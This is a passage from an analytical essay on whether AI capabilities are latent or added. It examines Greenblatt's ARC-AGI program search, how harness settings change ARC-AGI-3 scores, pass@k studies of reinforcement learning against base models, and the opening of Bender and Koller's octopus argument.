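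Greenblatt's method solved 50 percent of 100 puzzles drawn at random from the public test set. On 100 easier training puzzles he had kept aside, it solved 72 percent, compared with an average of 85 percent for people recruited online.

Greenblatt first announced the 50 percent as a record, because the best earlier system had scored 34 percent. Readers pointed out that the earlier system had scored 34 percent on hidden puzzles and 52 percent on the public ones, and he accepted the correction. A commenter also worried that GPT-4o had seen the public puzzles in training. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, later credited Greenblatt with 43 percent on a set that was not public, using 2,048 programs per puzzle. He had estimated that each doubling of the number of programs adds about three points, so using a quarter as many should have lowered the score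 by about six. The drop from 50 to 43 is roughly that size, which suggests that familiarity with the public puzzles had not helped much.

The better prompts and the correction step mattered more than the number of programs. Greenblatt estimated that his first prompt, without corrections, would have needed 1.5 million programs per puzzle to reach 50 percent. His improvements had the same effect as nearly 200 times more sampling, a measure similar to compute-equivalent gain.

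Chollet replied that the result supported his own view. He called the combination of a language model and a code interpreter "neurosymbolic", and said that writing many programs and keeping those that pass a check is program search. The number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length, so a search needs something to direct it toward promising ones, and a language model does that well. In his account, the adaptation came from the search, and GPT-4o supplied the intuition that guided it.

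Greenblatt argued that anyone who accepts the result has to give up one of three claims:

- Reaching 50 percent requires at least a little learning on each new puzzle.
- Choosing among a few thousand programs is not learning.
- Language models never learn while answering.

He conceded the last claim. He said the method works only if GPT-4o's guesses are already close to the right program, and that picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would fail. Chollet's reply comes close to conceding the second claim instead. They therefore disagree less about what happened than about how much credit GPT-4o and the interpreter each deserve, and neither could have scored 50 percent without the other. There is a separate dispute about whether one right program among thousands shows that a model had the ability all along.

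Greenblatt also objected that "neurosymbolic methods are necessary" is an empty claim if any use of Python makes a system neurosymbolic. Another reader answered that the claim could be proved false if a model scored highly by answering the puzzles directly from prompts. Something like that has since happened. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. But outsiders can't see what tools a company runs behind its interface, and ARC Prize still says that language models do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answer without reasoning first. It also suspects that developers have trained their models on many similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour numbering in its reasoning without having been told it.

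### The forecasts Greenblatt attached

Unlike most advocates, Greenblatt gave probabilities for what more effort would achieve. His benchmark for success was the typical performance of untrained people recruited online.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Next-generation models will substantially advance performance on ARC-AGI | 80% | Came true |
| Three top engineers with GPT-4o, the right to train it further, $10 million of compute and a year could beat typical people | 70% | Needs such a project |
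| The same team could reach 85 percent | 35% | Needs such a project |
| His exact method, on a next-generation model that sees much better, would beat typical people | 60% | Needs a rerun of his method |
| The same rerun would reach 85 percent | 30% | Needs a rerun of his method |

The forecast in the first row came true quickly. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's contest, gave a best score of 55.5 percent, up from 33, and called the unclaimed grand prize "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a preview of OpenAI's o3 did remarkably well on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at about the same time. The contest's rules would have excluded o3 because they barred closed models and limited computation. Sceptics would have forecast this too, however.

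The forecasts about GPT-4o itself are more relevant to latent ability, but scores from later models can't show whether they were right. Their threshold was also vague, because nobody had measured how typical people do on the public test set and Greenblatt could only guess that they score about 70 percent.

He based his forecasts about better vision on a separate test, in which GPT-4o could not report the colours in a picture of a grid larger than 12 by 12 cells, whatever the puzzle. He also said that GPT-4o was "very dumb" in other ways and that a smart person with only the text version would beat it. A next-generation model would presumably have better reasoning as well as better vision, so even a successful rerun would not show that poor vision had been the problem.

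*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub*, by someone who topped the leaderboard with Claude Sonnet 3.5, starts from the premise that language models generalise poorly. It then asks whether they already have the necessary intelligence and only need enough prodding.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 ARC Prize replaced the static grids with games, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but isn't told the rules or the aim. In the game G50T, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to plan each run so that ghosts hold switches open for the next run.

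Each level is scored by comparing the number of actions the model takes to finish it with the number a good human player takes. If the human takes *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above the human standard. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1 percent. Later levels carry more weight, and unfinished levels score zero. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. When the benchmark came out, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent.

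There are 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 each. The public games are easier, and ARC Prize warns that scores on them are not a valid measure of progress. To demonstrate this, it released a "harness" that scores 100 percent on all of them by replaying recordings of human players.

ARC Prize decided to calculate its official scores using the same short prompt for every model and no tools. It had hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and then tried the harnesses on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of the game TR87. On BP35, it scored 0.0 percent with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that gains on games the builders have seen don't carry over to unseen ones.

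The two examples do not quite show that. TR87 is not among the three games the researchers built on, so unless the Duke team had seen it some other way, the team's harness succeeded on one unseen game and failed on another. This suggests that the harness worked unevenly, but an advocate of unhobbling could also cite TR87. ARC Prize itself infers from the TR87 result that models can see the grids well enough and can solve such games with the right hand-made strategy.

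### One model at 62.7 and 99.9 percent

Four months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the hidden games and 13.3 percent on the public ones. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI examined its attempts and attributed the low scores to the test setup. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and replace old turns with a summary, which the company calls compaction. With retained reasoning and compaction enabled, Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games and used a sixth as many output tokens.

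The gap became much more obvious with the next model in September. ARC Prize reported these scores on a hidden set in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the plain setup, and the Provider Adapter uses the features a model's developer designed for managing long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
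| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the 99.9 percent score beside Sol's 7.8 percent. A footnote says that the company changed two settings to match real use and that neither targets ARC-AGI-3. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly objects that the two scores come from different harnesses. With nothing else changed, the comparison is 7.8 against 62.7 percent, which is still an enormous improvement. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* wrongly adds that the Provider Adapter is closed to OpenAI's rivals. ARC Prize's code has adapters for other companies' models too.

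ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models when each has to decide for itself what to write down, and it believes a future AGI should succeed under those conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter to show how well a model does with the memory its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels which harness produced each. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, but it concedes that it had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

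In the bottom row of the table, where reasoning effort was set to none, Astra should have had little private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. So most of that gain probably came from summarising old turns instead of deleting them.

A later experiment on another model suggests the same conclusion. In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games and changed the harness one step at a time.

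| Harness | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard: deletes old turns, invites the model to take notes | 9.2 |
| Summarises old turns, invites notes | 63.1 |
| Summarises old turns, no invitation | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter: summarises, and keeps the model's reasoning | 71.8 |

Summaries alone recovered 86 percent of the gap between the Standard harness and the adapter. The split between summaries and retained reasoning is less certain, because Lencevicius chose games with a large known gap and counted only one run for each combination, and two runs of the Standard harness on the same game scored 58 and 18. He had preregistered two rival predictions, one that retained reasoning would account for at least half the gap, and another that summaries would account for much of it and retained reasoning for at most half. Neither held under his original rules. The first held after he amended the rules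 and replaced one failed run. He reports both outcomes, and the conclusion depends on that single run.

The same study tests the memory explanation independently, on tasks with no puzzle to solve. A small OpenAI model had to recall a fact from earlier in a long exchange. With the full history, it answered correctly in all 200 trials. When the harness had deleted the fact but the model could look it up, it did so and again got all 200 right. When it could not look the fact up, it got 15 right, about what guessing would give. A small Anthropic model showed the same contrast. Deleting old turns can therefore cause failures that don't reflect how well a model reasons.

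### Three comparisons

A higher score with added software leaves open whether the software released an ability or supplied one. Three comparisons help to tell these apart:

- **The same add-on on a weaker model.** If the software solves the puzzles by itself, a weaker model should score about as well.
- **The same add-on on tasks its builders had not seen.** If the gain comes from the builders' knowledge of particular puzzles, it should disappear.
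- **The same add-on with something simple in place of the model.** If a random player or a fixed search does as well, the score says nothing about the model.

Researchers have tried the same add-on with weaker models several times, and the scores depended heavily on the model. VISTA, a harness that gives a model images of the game and a complete memory of past screens, reportedly reaches 100 percent on the public games with Claude Opus 5. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), the same harness reached 59.3 percent with the older Opus 4.8 and 25.9 percent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three models a complete log of the game to search with code. The log raised each model's score by 15.7 to 21.0 points, but the models started from very different scores. GPT-5.5 rose from 24.0 to 41.2 percent, while Anthropic's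 Fable 5 averaged 97.4 percent across the 25 games, though it was allowed more actions and was scored on the better of two runs for most games. With an average that high, Fable 5 must have scored at least 35 percent on BP35, where Opus 4.6 had scored zero with the earlier Duke harness.

This shows that the software does not play the game alone. It does not show that the weaker models had hidden abilities, because a stronger model may make better use of the same tools. Fox and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 23.1 percent when it could only read the log, no better than a coding agent without the log. Searching the log with text patterns raised the score to 27.2 percent, and Python raised it to 38.3 percent. So the add-on gave GPT-5.5 a record of the game, and the gain came when the model wrote programs to examine it. Those programs did much of the calculating, as the interpreter had for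 GPT-4o. ARC Prize likewise treats Astra's results in PRO-LONG as the combined performance of model and tools, because its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

There is less evidence on unseen tasks, because most of the impressive scores come from the public games. NVIDIA advertises that its AVO system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 percent, but the 100 is for public games and the 30 is ARC Prize's figure for hidden ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that one prize-winning entry in the contest on hidden games did best with all its extra components switched off. The entry's author found the public games a poor guide to the leaderboard. However, Astra's 99.9 percent comes from hidden games, with settings that OpenAI also uses elsewhere. PRO-LONG also helped in a very different game, the dungeon crawler NetHack. Over five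 successive attempts, GPT-5.6 reached an average best score of 24.5 percent with the log and 13.5 percent without it.

Replayed recordings score 100 percent on the public games without a language model. On ARC-AGI-1, the winner of the 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles, also without a language model, by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. That is well short of Greenblatt's 43 percent, although the puzzles were different and the operations contained a good deal of human insight. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize rejected any game in which random play would beat a level more than once in 10,000 tries, apart from easy opening levels. A random player ignores its history, so a better memory could not raise its score. Astra's gain from the adapter therefore can't have come from the memory alone.

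Harnesses that let a model write code have not been compared with a fixed search program. Fox and colleagues compared their agent with one that lacked the log, but not with a fixed search program that had it. An experimenter could run such a program on the same games, with the same log and number of actions, and subtract its score from the language model's.

Astra's improvement on the hidden games passes these checks better than any other result here. The two settings were general, the games were unseen, and the weaker Sol reached only 38.3 percent with the same settings, even on easier games. The settings brought out Astra's ability to play with an intact memory. Playing as well by keeping good notes is a separate ability, which Astra's 62.7 percent suggests it lacks.

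### What a fixed harness settles

For these games, the list of assumptions behind a failed test must also include that the harness was adequate. If both sides accept that assumption before the test, the advocate can't reject it afterwards, and a low score counts directly against the claim that the model can play with that harness. The rise in scores on the Standard harness from 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 30.2 percent in July and 62.7 percent in September is informative because a better harness can't explain it. Training might explain it, since developers have been able to study the public games since March and make more like them.

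Advocates can still argue that the fixed harness constrains the model. A person playing one of these games remembers the last move and the reason for it, but the Standard harness deletes the model's private reasoning each turn. OpenAI trains its models to work with that reasoning kept. Sceptics answer that the Standard prompt tells the model its whole reply will carry over, so it can write down whatever it needs, and Astra did this in its own compact shorthand. The two sides disagree about whether managing one's own memory is part of the ability being tested, much as Webb's and Mitchell's sides disagreed about counting and analogy.

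Publishing scores from two fixed harnesses makes the excuse easier to check. If lost memory explains a model's low score on the Standard harness, the score should rise sharply with the adapter. If it doesn't, the advocate needs another explanation. Sol's record shows how one explanation can follow another. The two settings that OpenAI blamed accounted for 25 of the 87 points that Sol was missing on the public games. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), NVIDIA researchers then reached 85.1 percent with Sol by giving it an environment for writing and running code, plus a 50-line guide that told it to build a working model of each game. OpenAI had found a real constraint, but most of the later gain came from software that also supplied a strategy.

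## Whether reinforcement learning releases an ability or adds one

Aschenbrenner counted post-training as unhobbling, although it changes the model's parameters and a harness does not. This could make the word "latent" meaningless, because if training counts as removing a constraint, anything a model learns in training can be described afterwards as something it had all along. By the same reasoning, everyone who will one day take a French course already has latent French, when they only have the capacity to learn it.

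In a January 2026 blog post called *Retroactively Validated Hype*, the statistician Andrew Gelman described a related pattern. In year T, a company falsely claims that its AI can do something. In year T+1, the AI can do it, or something like it, so the hype was "retroactively validated". Gelman contrasts this with ordinary hype, like that surrounding the blood-testing company Theranos, whose claims never came true.

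His example came from the economist Gary Smith, who collects chatbot failures. Abhijit Mahabal had told OpenAI's o1 about a version of chess in which knights and bishops swap both their starting squares and their moves. This changes only the names of the pieces, but o1 praised the game's "fresh layer of complexity". Readers of the post then tried newer models. One said that a later OpenAI model immediately recognized that only the names had changed. Another found that Google's fast Gemini 3 failed and its slower "thinking" version noticed the mistake. That reader warned, however, that the puzzle was by then on the internet. So the improvement may have come from longer thinking, more training, or having seen the answer.

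None of this makes the earlier claim true. Anyone who says that o1 had the ability anyway has to test that claim on o1. The standard test is to let the older model try the same problem many times.

### One success in a thousand attempts

*Pass@k* is the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails all *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so for that problem

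pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries on average (*p* = 0.001), its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

Over a whole test, pass@k is the average across problems, and one model can score higher than another at small *k* but lower at large *k*. For example, one model might solve half the problems half the time and never solve the others, while a second solves every problem one time in twenty. With one attempt per problem, the first scores 25 percent and the second 5 percent. With 100 attempts, the first scores 50 percent and the second 99 percent. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, and pass@k at large *k* measures how many it can solve at all.

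But with enough attempts, guessing also solves many problems. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students, is now a common test of language models. As *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guesses at random is right with probability 0.001 and has the same 63 percent chance of getting the answer at least once in 1,000 attempts.

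If the number of attempts, *k*, is unlimited, almost any ability is latent, because a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to nearly every possible text, including the correct solution to any problem. The claim that a model can succeed given enough attempts is then true of nearly every model and task, so it doesn't distinguish between them. An informative claim needs a fixed *k* and a baseline, which is the score that guessing would reach in *k* attempts.

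The chance of succeeding at random matters as much as the number of attempts. Greenblatt sampled thousands of programs from GPT-4o for each ARC-AGI puzzle. Random Python would almost never reproduce every example grid, so even one correct program in thousands is evidence of some ability. One correct AIME answer in thousands is not, because the answers are integers from 0 to 999 and random guessing would do at least as well.

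### Where the curves cross

Developers usually teach models to reason through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely and the others less likely. If every answer fails, the model learns nothing from that problem. This is a reason to suspect that the training mostly releases abilities, since it can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally.

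In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning to test whether the training releases an ability or adds one. For mathematics, they used base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion. They gave these models six tests, from grade-school word problems to AIME, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For programming and questions about images, they started from models that already had some post-training.

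The trained models were ahead on a single attempt, by nearly 30 points in one case. As *k*, the number of attempts, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt, which put those models at a disadvantage.

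They then trained the 7-billion model themselves and measured it along the way:

| Training steps | New problems of the training kind, 1 attempt | Same, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | Same, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Reliability nearly tripled on the new problems and more than doubled on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Reach stayed about the same and then shrank. The decline isn't as universal as Yue and colleagues suggest when they write that base models "consistently" surpass the trained ones. On MATH500, each of the six training algorithms they tried produced a model that scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model at *k* = 256.

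Yue and colleagues knew that lucky guesses could inflate their results, and checked for them in three ways:

- They read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems, those a model got right less than 5 percent of the time. Of 25 such grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one sound solution. The trained model managed 23 out of 25.
- On AIME they first removed problems that the 7-billion base model could occasionally get right without any reasoning, which left 18 of 30. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound solution to five of the six they could judge, and the trained model to four of six.
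- They included programming problems, where a program has to pass a set of tests and a lucky guess is nearly impossible. The curves crossed there too.

These checks answer most of the worry, but the AIME part rests on about half a dozen problems. Yue and colleagues also list which of the 30 problems each model could solve. The base model solved 23 and the trained model 19, but these counts prove little on their own. If the lists come from the same 1,024 attempts per problem as the curves, blind guessing would also be expected to solve 19. The models were not guessing blindly, because the base model solved all 19 problems that the trained model did, and randomly chosen sets of those sizes would overlap completely only about once in 6,000 times. Still, the two models may have found the same answers easy to guess.

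Their broadest conclusion, that *all* the reasoning of the trained model already exists in the base model, goes beyond the evidence. It relies partly on perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability, on average, to the tokens of a text. The base model had low perplexity on the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. But an average can hide a few crucial tokens that the base model is unlikely to produce. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model is ten times less likely than the trained model to choose the right token at 20 of them and equally likely at the rest. Its perplexity is then only about 5 percent higher, but its chance of writing the whole solution is 10²⁰ times lower.

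The method can detect abilities added by training, and it did so in one comparison. In *distillation*, developers train a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, rather than on solutions it wrote itself. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every *k*.

### The same test in 2026

Later experiments mostly find the same pattern, in which training raises a model's success rate on a single attempt but lowers it over many attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised its pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may amount to one problem.

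*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gave the same base model up to 1,024 attempts at each question. The table compares some of the paper's results with the scores expected from blind guessing, calculated with the formula above. GPQA-Diamond is a set of four-choice science questions.

| Attempts | AIME 2024, base | AIME 2024, trained | Blind guessing, AIME | GPQA-Diamond, base | Blind guessing, four choices |
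|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 0.1% | 36.7% | 25% |
| 16 | 51.4% | 67.2% | 1.6% | 91.1% | 99% |
| 256 | 75.9% | 78.9% | 23% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 64% | 100% | 100% |

The GPQA-Diamond scores do not measure latent ability, because random guessing would beat the base model from 16 attempts on. The AIME scores are informative up to about 64 attempts, since guessing contributes little there. At 16 attempts, the base model solves about half the problems, while guessing would solve fewer than 2 percent. The crossover that gets most of the attention comes at 1,024 attempts, where the base model overtakes the trained one by 27 problems to 25. Guessing alone would be expected to solve 19 problems at that point, so the measurement is least reliable there.

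### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen and others at Microsoft Research Asia centred their reply on this objection. They argued that base models often reach correct answers by faulty reasoning and that pass@k counts those answers as successes. They replaced pass@k with CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are right. There were too many solutions to read, so they had an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 judge each one several times and checked some of its verdicts by hand.

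They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, one of the pairs Yue and colleagues had used. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every *k* up to 1,024, on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have remembered the answers.

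The result was weaker elsewhere. On two easier sets the base model needed only a few tries, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues blame a mismatch between Minerva, which has many physics questions, and the training data, which contained only maths problems with whole-number answers. They offered this explanation after seeing the result and report no test of it, though it could be tested by training on physics. The judge is also a weak point, because a model descended from a reasoning model might prefer solutions written in the style of reasoning models, and hand checks of a few hard problems can't exclude that.

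Programming problems avoid the need for a judge. Wen and colleagues cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), whose reinforcement-trained model kept its lead up to 1,024 attempts on recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test. A follow-up, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), found that the gain from training shrank on AIME 2025 from 8.3 points at 8 attempts to 1.2 points at 128, but was still 5 points at 128 attempts on the programming problems. The follow-up attributes the difference to AIME's small range of answers. Blind guessing can't be the whole reason, because 128 blind guesses solve only 12 percent of problems. But a model that has narrowed the answer to a few dozen numbers would guess far better.

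These results conflict with Yue and colleagues' programming results, possibly because the models had different training before reinforcement learning began. Both AceReason models had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, and their training on code was long and carefully staged. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the question "a fundamental and unresolved debate".

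### Problems the base model never solved

The clearest way to show that training adds an ability is to teach a model to solve problems that the base model never solves. The ProRL project, led by Mingjie Liu, claimed to have done this by training for much longer than usual. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ProRL's gains came on tasks where the base model did badly, such as puzzles with letters laid out in a grid. Wen and colleagues add that the ProRL researchers saw new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. ProRL trained on a mixture of many kinds of problem, so it is hard to tell what the model learned from each.

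Sun and colleagues built a cleaner case from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. For example, the factory might have to accept every robot whose tape contains the sequence green, green, red, blue, blue. They turned the game into a small new programming language and wrote new puzzles for it, so no model could have seen the solutions. Qwen3-4B, which had already been through ordinary post-training, solved none of the 100 test puzzles of this kind in 128 attempts each.

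Ordinary reinforcement learning got nowhere, since no attempt ever succeeded. Their solution had two stages:

1. They gave the model partial credit for each test that its program passed. This got it away from zero, but the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1 percent.
2. They switched to credit for fully correct programs only. For about 450 steps almost nothing happened, and then the score suddenly climbed to nearly 100 percent.

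This training added something by any reasonable budget of attempts, though a defender of latent ability can say that 128 were too few. The model did write more answers than that in training, about 470 per puzzle in those 450 steps alone. But if it made 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles and all 12,800 failed, its average success rate was almost certainly below 1 in 4,000. After training, it succeeded nearly every time. The partial credit also gave the model information it could not have produced for itself.

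The ability that reinforcement learning added was narrow. With the same recipe, the score stayed at zero on a harder kind of Manufactoria puzzle. In a separate experiment, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It could then combine skills it had learned separately, such as simulating a moving box and simulating gravity, with 60 to 70 percent success. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a new idea, such as simulating a ball that repeats its path exactly.

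Two 2026 papers also claim that training expands the set of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a general test: whether a model can solve problems after training that it could not solve before, given the same large number of attempts. *KARL* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. After three rounds of training, its model scored as well in one attempt as the base model, GLM 4.5 Air, did with the best of eight. Its best of two beat the base model's best of sixteen. *KARL* presents this as evidence of new ability.

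That evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose a task is either passed or failed and the base model has the same chance *p* on every problem. If one attempt by the trained model succeeds as often as at least one of eight attempts by the base model, the trained model fails an attempt with probability (1 − *p*)⁸. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁶, which is the base model's chance of failing sixteen times. A model that had only become more reliable would therefore show almost the same result. Yue and colleagues' curves crossed at tens or hundreds of attempts, so a comparison that stops at sixteen can't distinguish between the two explanations.

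### Recovering the gain without training

If training only releases an ability, some method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged might release it too. In 2025, Karan and Du proposed one called power sampling. A model normally picks its words according to their probabilities. Power sampling raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, here the fourth, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. Karan and Du reported scores on MATH500 close to those from reinforcement learning.

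Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to reproduce this and to test several other methods on equal terms. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, which raised its single-attempt score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. Power sampling did not reliably help on AIME. On MATH500 it recovered between 18 and 27 percent of the gain from training, depending on the model. It made answers more reliable but did not increase the number of problems solved in eight attempts, which was 400 of 500, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling.

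The trained model nearly always began its answers with "Alright". Forcing the untrained model to begin with that word, then letting it continue freely, raised its score to 13.2 percent, which is 35 percent of the gain from training. A model can't learn mathematics from one word, so this is a small but real release of existing ability. Its size is uncertain, because forcing "Alright, I" instead raised the score to only 11.6 percent, or 17 percent of the gain. The trained model also had a habit of writing "Wait", but a rule that inserted that word after formulas in the untrained model's answers cut the score to 4.5 percent.

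Zhang and colleagues combined the two models, using the trained model's choice wherever their preferred next tokens differed and letting the untrained model write everything else. The trained model supplied about 4 percent of the tokens, and the combination recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. But the answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so the trained model made about 250 choices in each, and the result doesn't show that the untrained model could have written them alone. Zhang and colleagues call their method a diagnostic and write that it doesn't settle whether training creates new paths of reasoning.

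Zhang and colleagues also describe work by Venhoff and others, who found that "thinking" models mainly learn when to use behaviours that base models already have, such as checking a step. The experiment with "Wait" fits this view, because the trained model writes the word often and benefits from it, while a fixed rule puts it in the wrong places. But if good reasoning consists mostly of knowing when to check a step, a model that learns this has learned to reason better. Whether training has released an ability or added one depends on whether knowing when to use a behaviour counts as part of the ability.

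In a cleaner example of release, only the amount of computation changes. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal steps as often as the user chooses before producing a word. The model was asked to complete a sentence about glow sticks that didn't fit in jars by naming what was too big. It wrongly preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and correctly preferred "glow sticks" after more. Its parameters were the same throughout, so the training that let it answer correctly had already happened.

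### A fair test of "it was already there"

An advocate who says that a model had an ability before training can put the claim at risk in four steps:

1. Choose the model, the problems and the number of attempts before looking at any answers.
2. Calculate what guessing would score with that number of attempts, and prefer tasks where it would score close to zero.
3. Use the untrained model. Prompts and extra computation are allowed if the advocate names them beforehand, but help from the trained model is not.
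4. Read a sample of the right answers to see whether the reasoning is sound.

The choice of budget is a matter of judgment. If a model's chance of solving a problem is at least 3/*k*, it has about a 95 percent chance or better of solving it at least once in *k* attempts. A budget of 64 attempts is therefore usually enough to detect success rates of about 5 percent or more, and a budget of 1,024 is usually enough for rates above 0.3 percent. A teacher would call a student who solved a type of problem one time in twenty shaky, but would attribute three successes in a thousand to luck.

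No published result meets all four conditions, but some come close enough to judge:

| Claim that the ability was already there | Untrained model's record | Blind guessing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model failed before training and solved after | Right 23.5% of the time; all 29 solved within 64 attempts | Close to zero | Passed |
| Qwen3-14B on AIME 2024 | 51% within 16 attempts, 90% within 1,024 | 1.6% and 64% | Passed for about half the problems, undecided for the rest |
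| Qwen3-14B on GPQA-Diamond | 100% within 1,024 attempts | 99% within 16 | No evidence |
| Qwen2.5-32B on AIME, counting only sound reasoning | Behind the trained model at every budget up to 1,024 | Mostly filtered out | Failed in part |
| Qwen3-4B on new Manufactoria puzzles | None solved in 128 attempts each | Close to zero | Failed |

The result in the first row comes from *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). Its untrained model got those 29 problems wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, and training appeared to fix them, but sampling showed that the untrained model could already solve each one. In the same experiments, much of the improvement from short training was in formatting, such as putting the answer where the scoring program looked for it. But over 2,000 more training steps, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 percent even under lenient scoring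 that ignored format. So a single training run can first release an ability and then add to it.

Reinforcement learning can release an ability or add one, depending on how the model is trained. Short training with standard methods, on problems the model can already sometimes solve, mostly releases an existing ability. Training with partial credit, staged problems or solutions from a stronger model has taught models things they would not have found in any reasonable number of attempts.

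Someone with access to both the base and post-trained models could apply the same test to Aschenbrenner's best evidence, the rise in GPT-4's score on METR's agent tasks, by running the base model 64 times on each task that only the post-trained version completed. Tasks with many steps are hard to complete by luck, so each success would be evidence of the ability. If the base model completed most of the tasks at least once, OpenAI's training released an ability that GPT-4 already had. If it completed almost none, the training added the ability, and calling it unhobbling would be the retroactive validation that Gelman described.

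## The octopus argument and the sceptics' own predictions

Advocates of unhobbling often answer the charge by saying that sceptics protect their own view from refutation just as carefully. A sceptical argument from 2020 is a good test of this reply, because it includes specific predictions about what language models would fail to do.

### An octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. (NLU is natural language understanding.) Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller works on computational linguistics at Saarland University. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, its *form*. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language, namely what the speaker intends to communicate. They write it as

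M ⊆ E × I,

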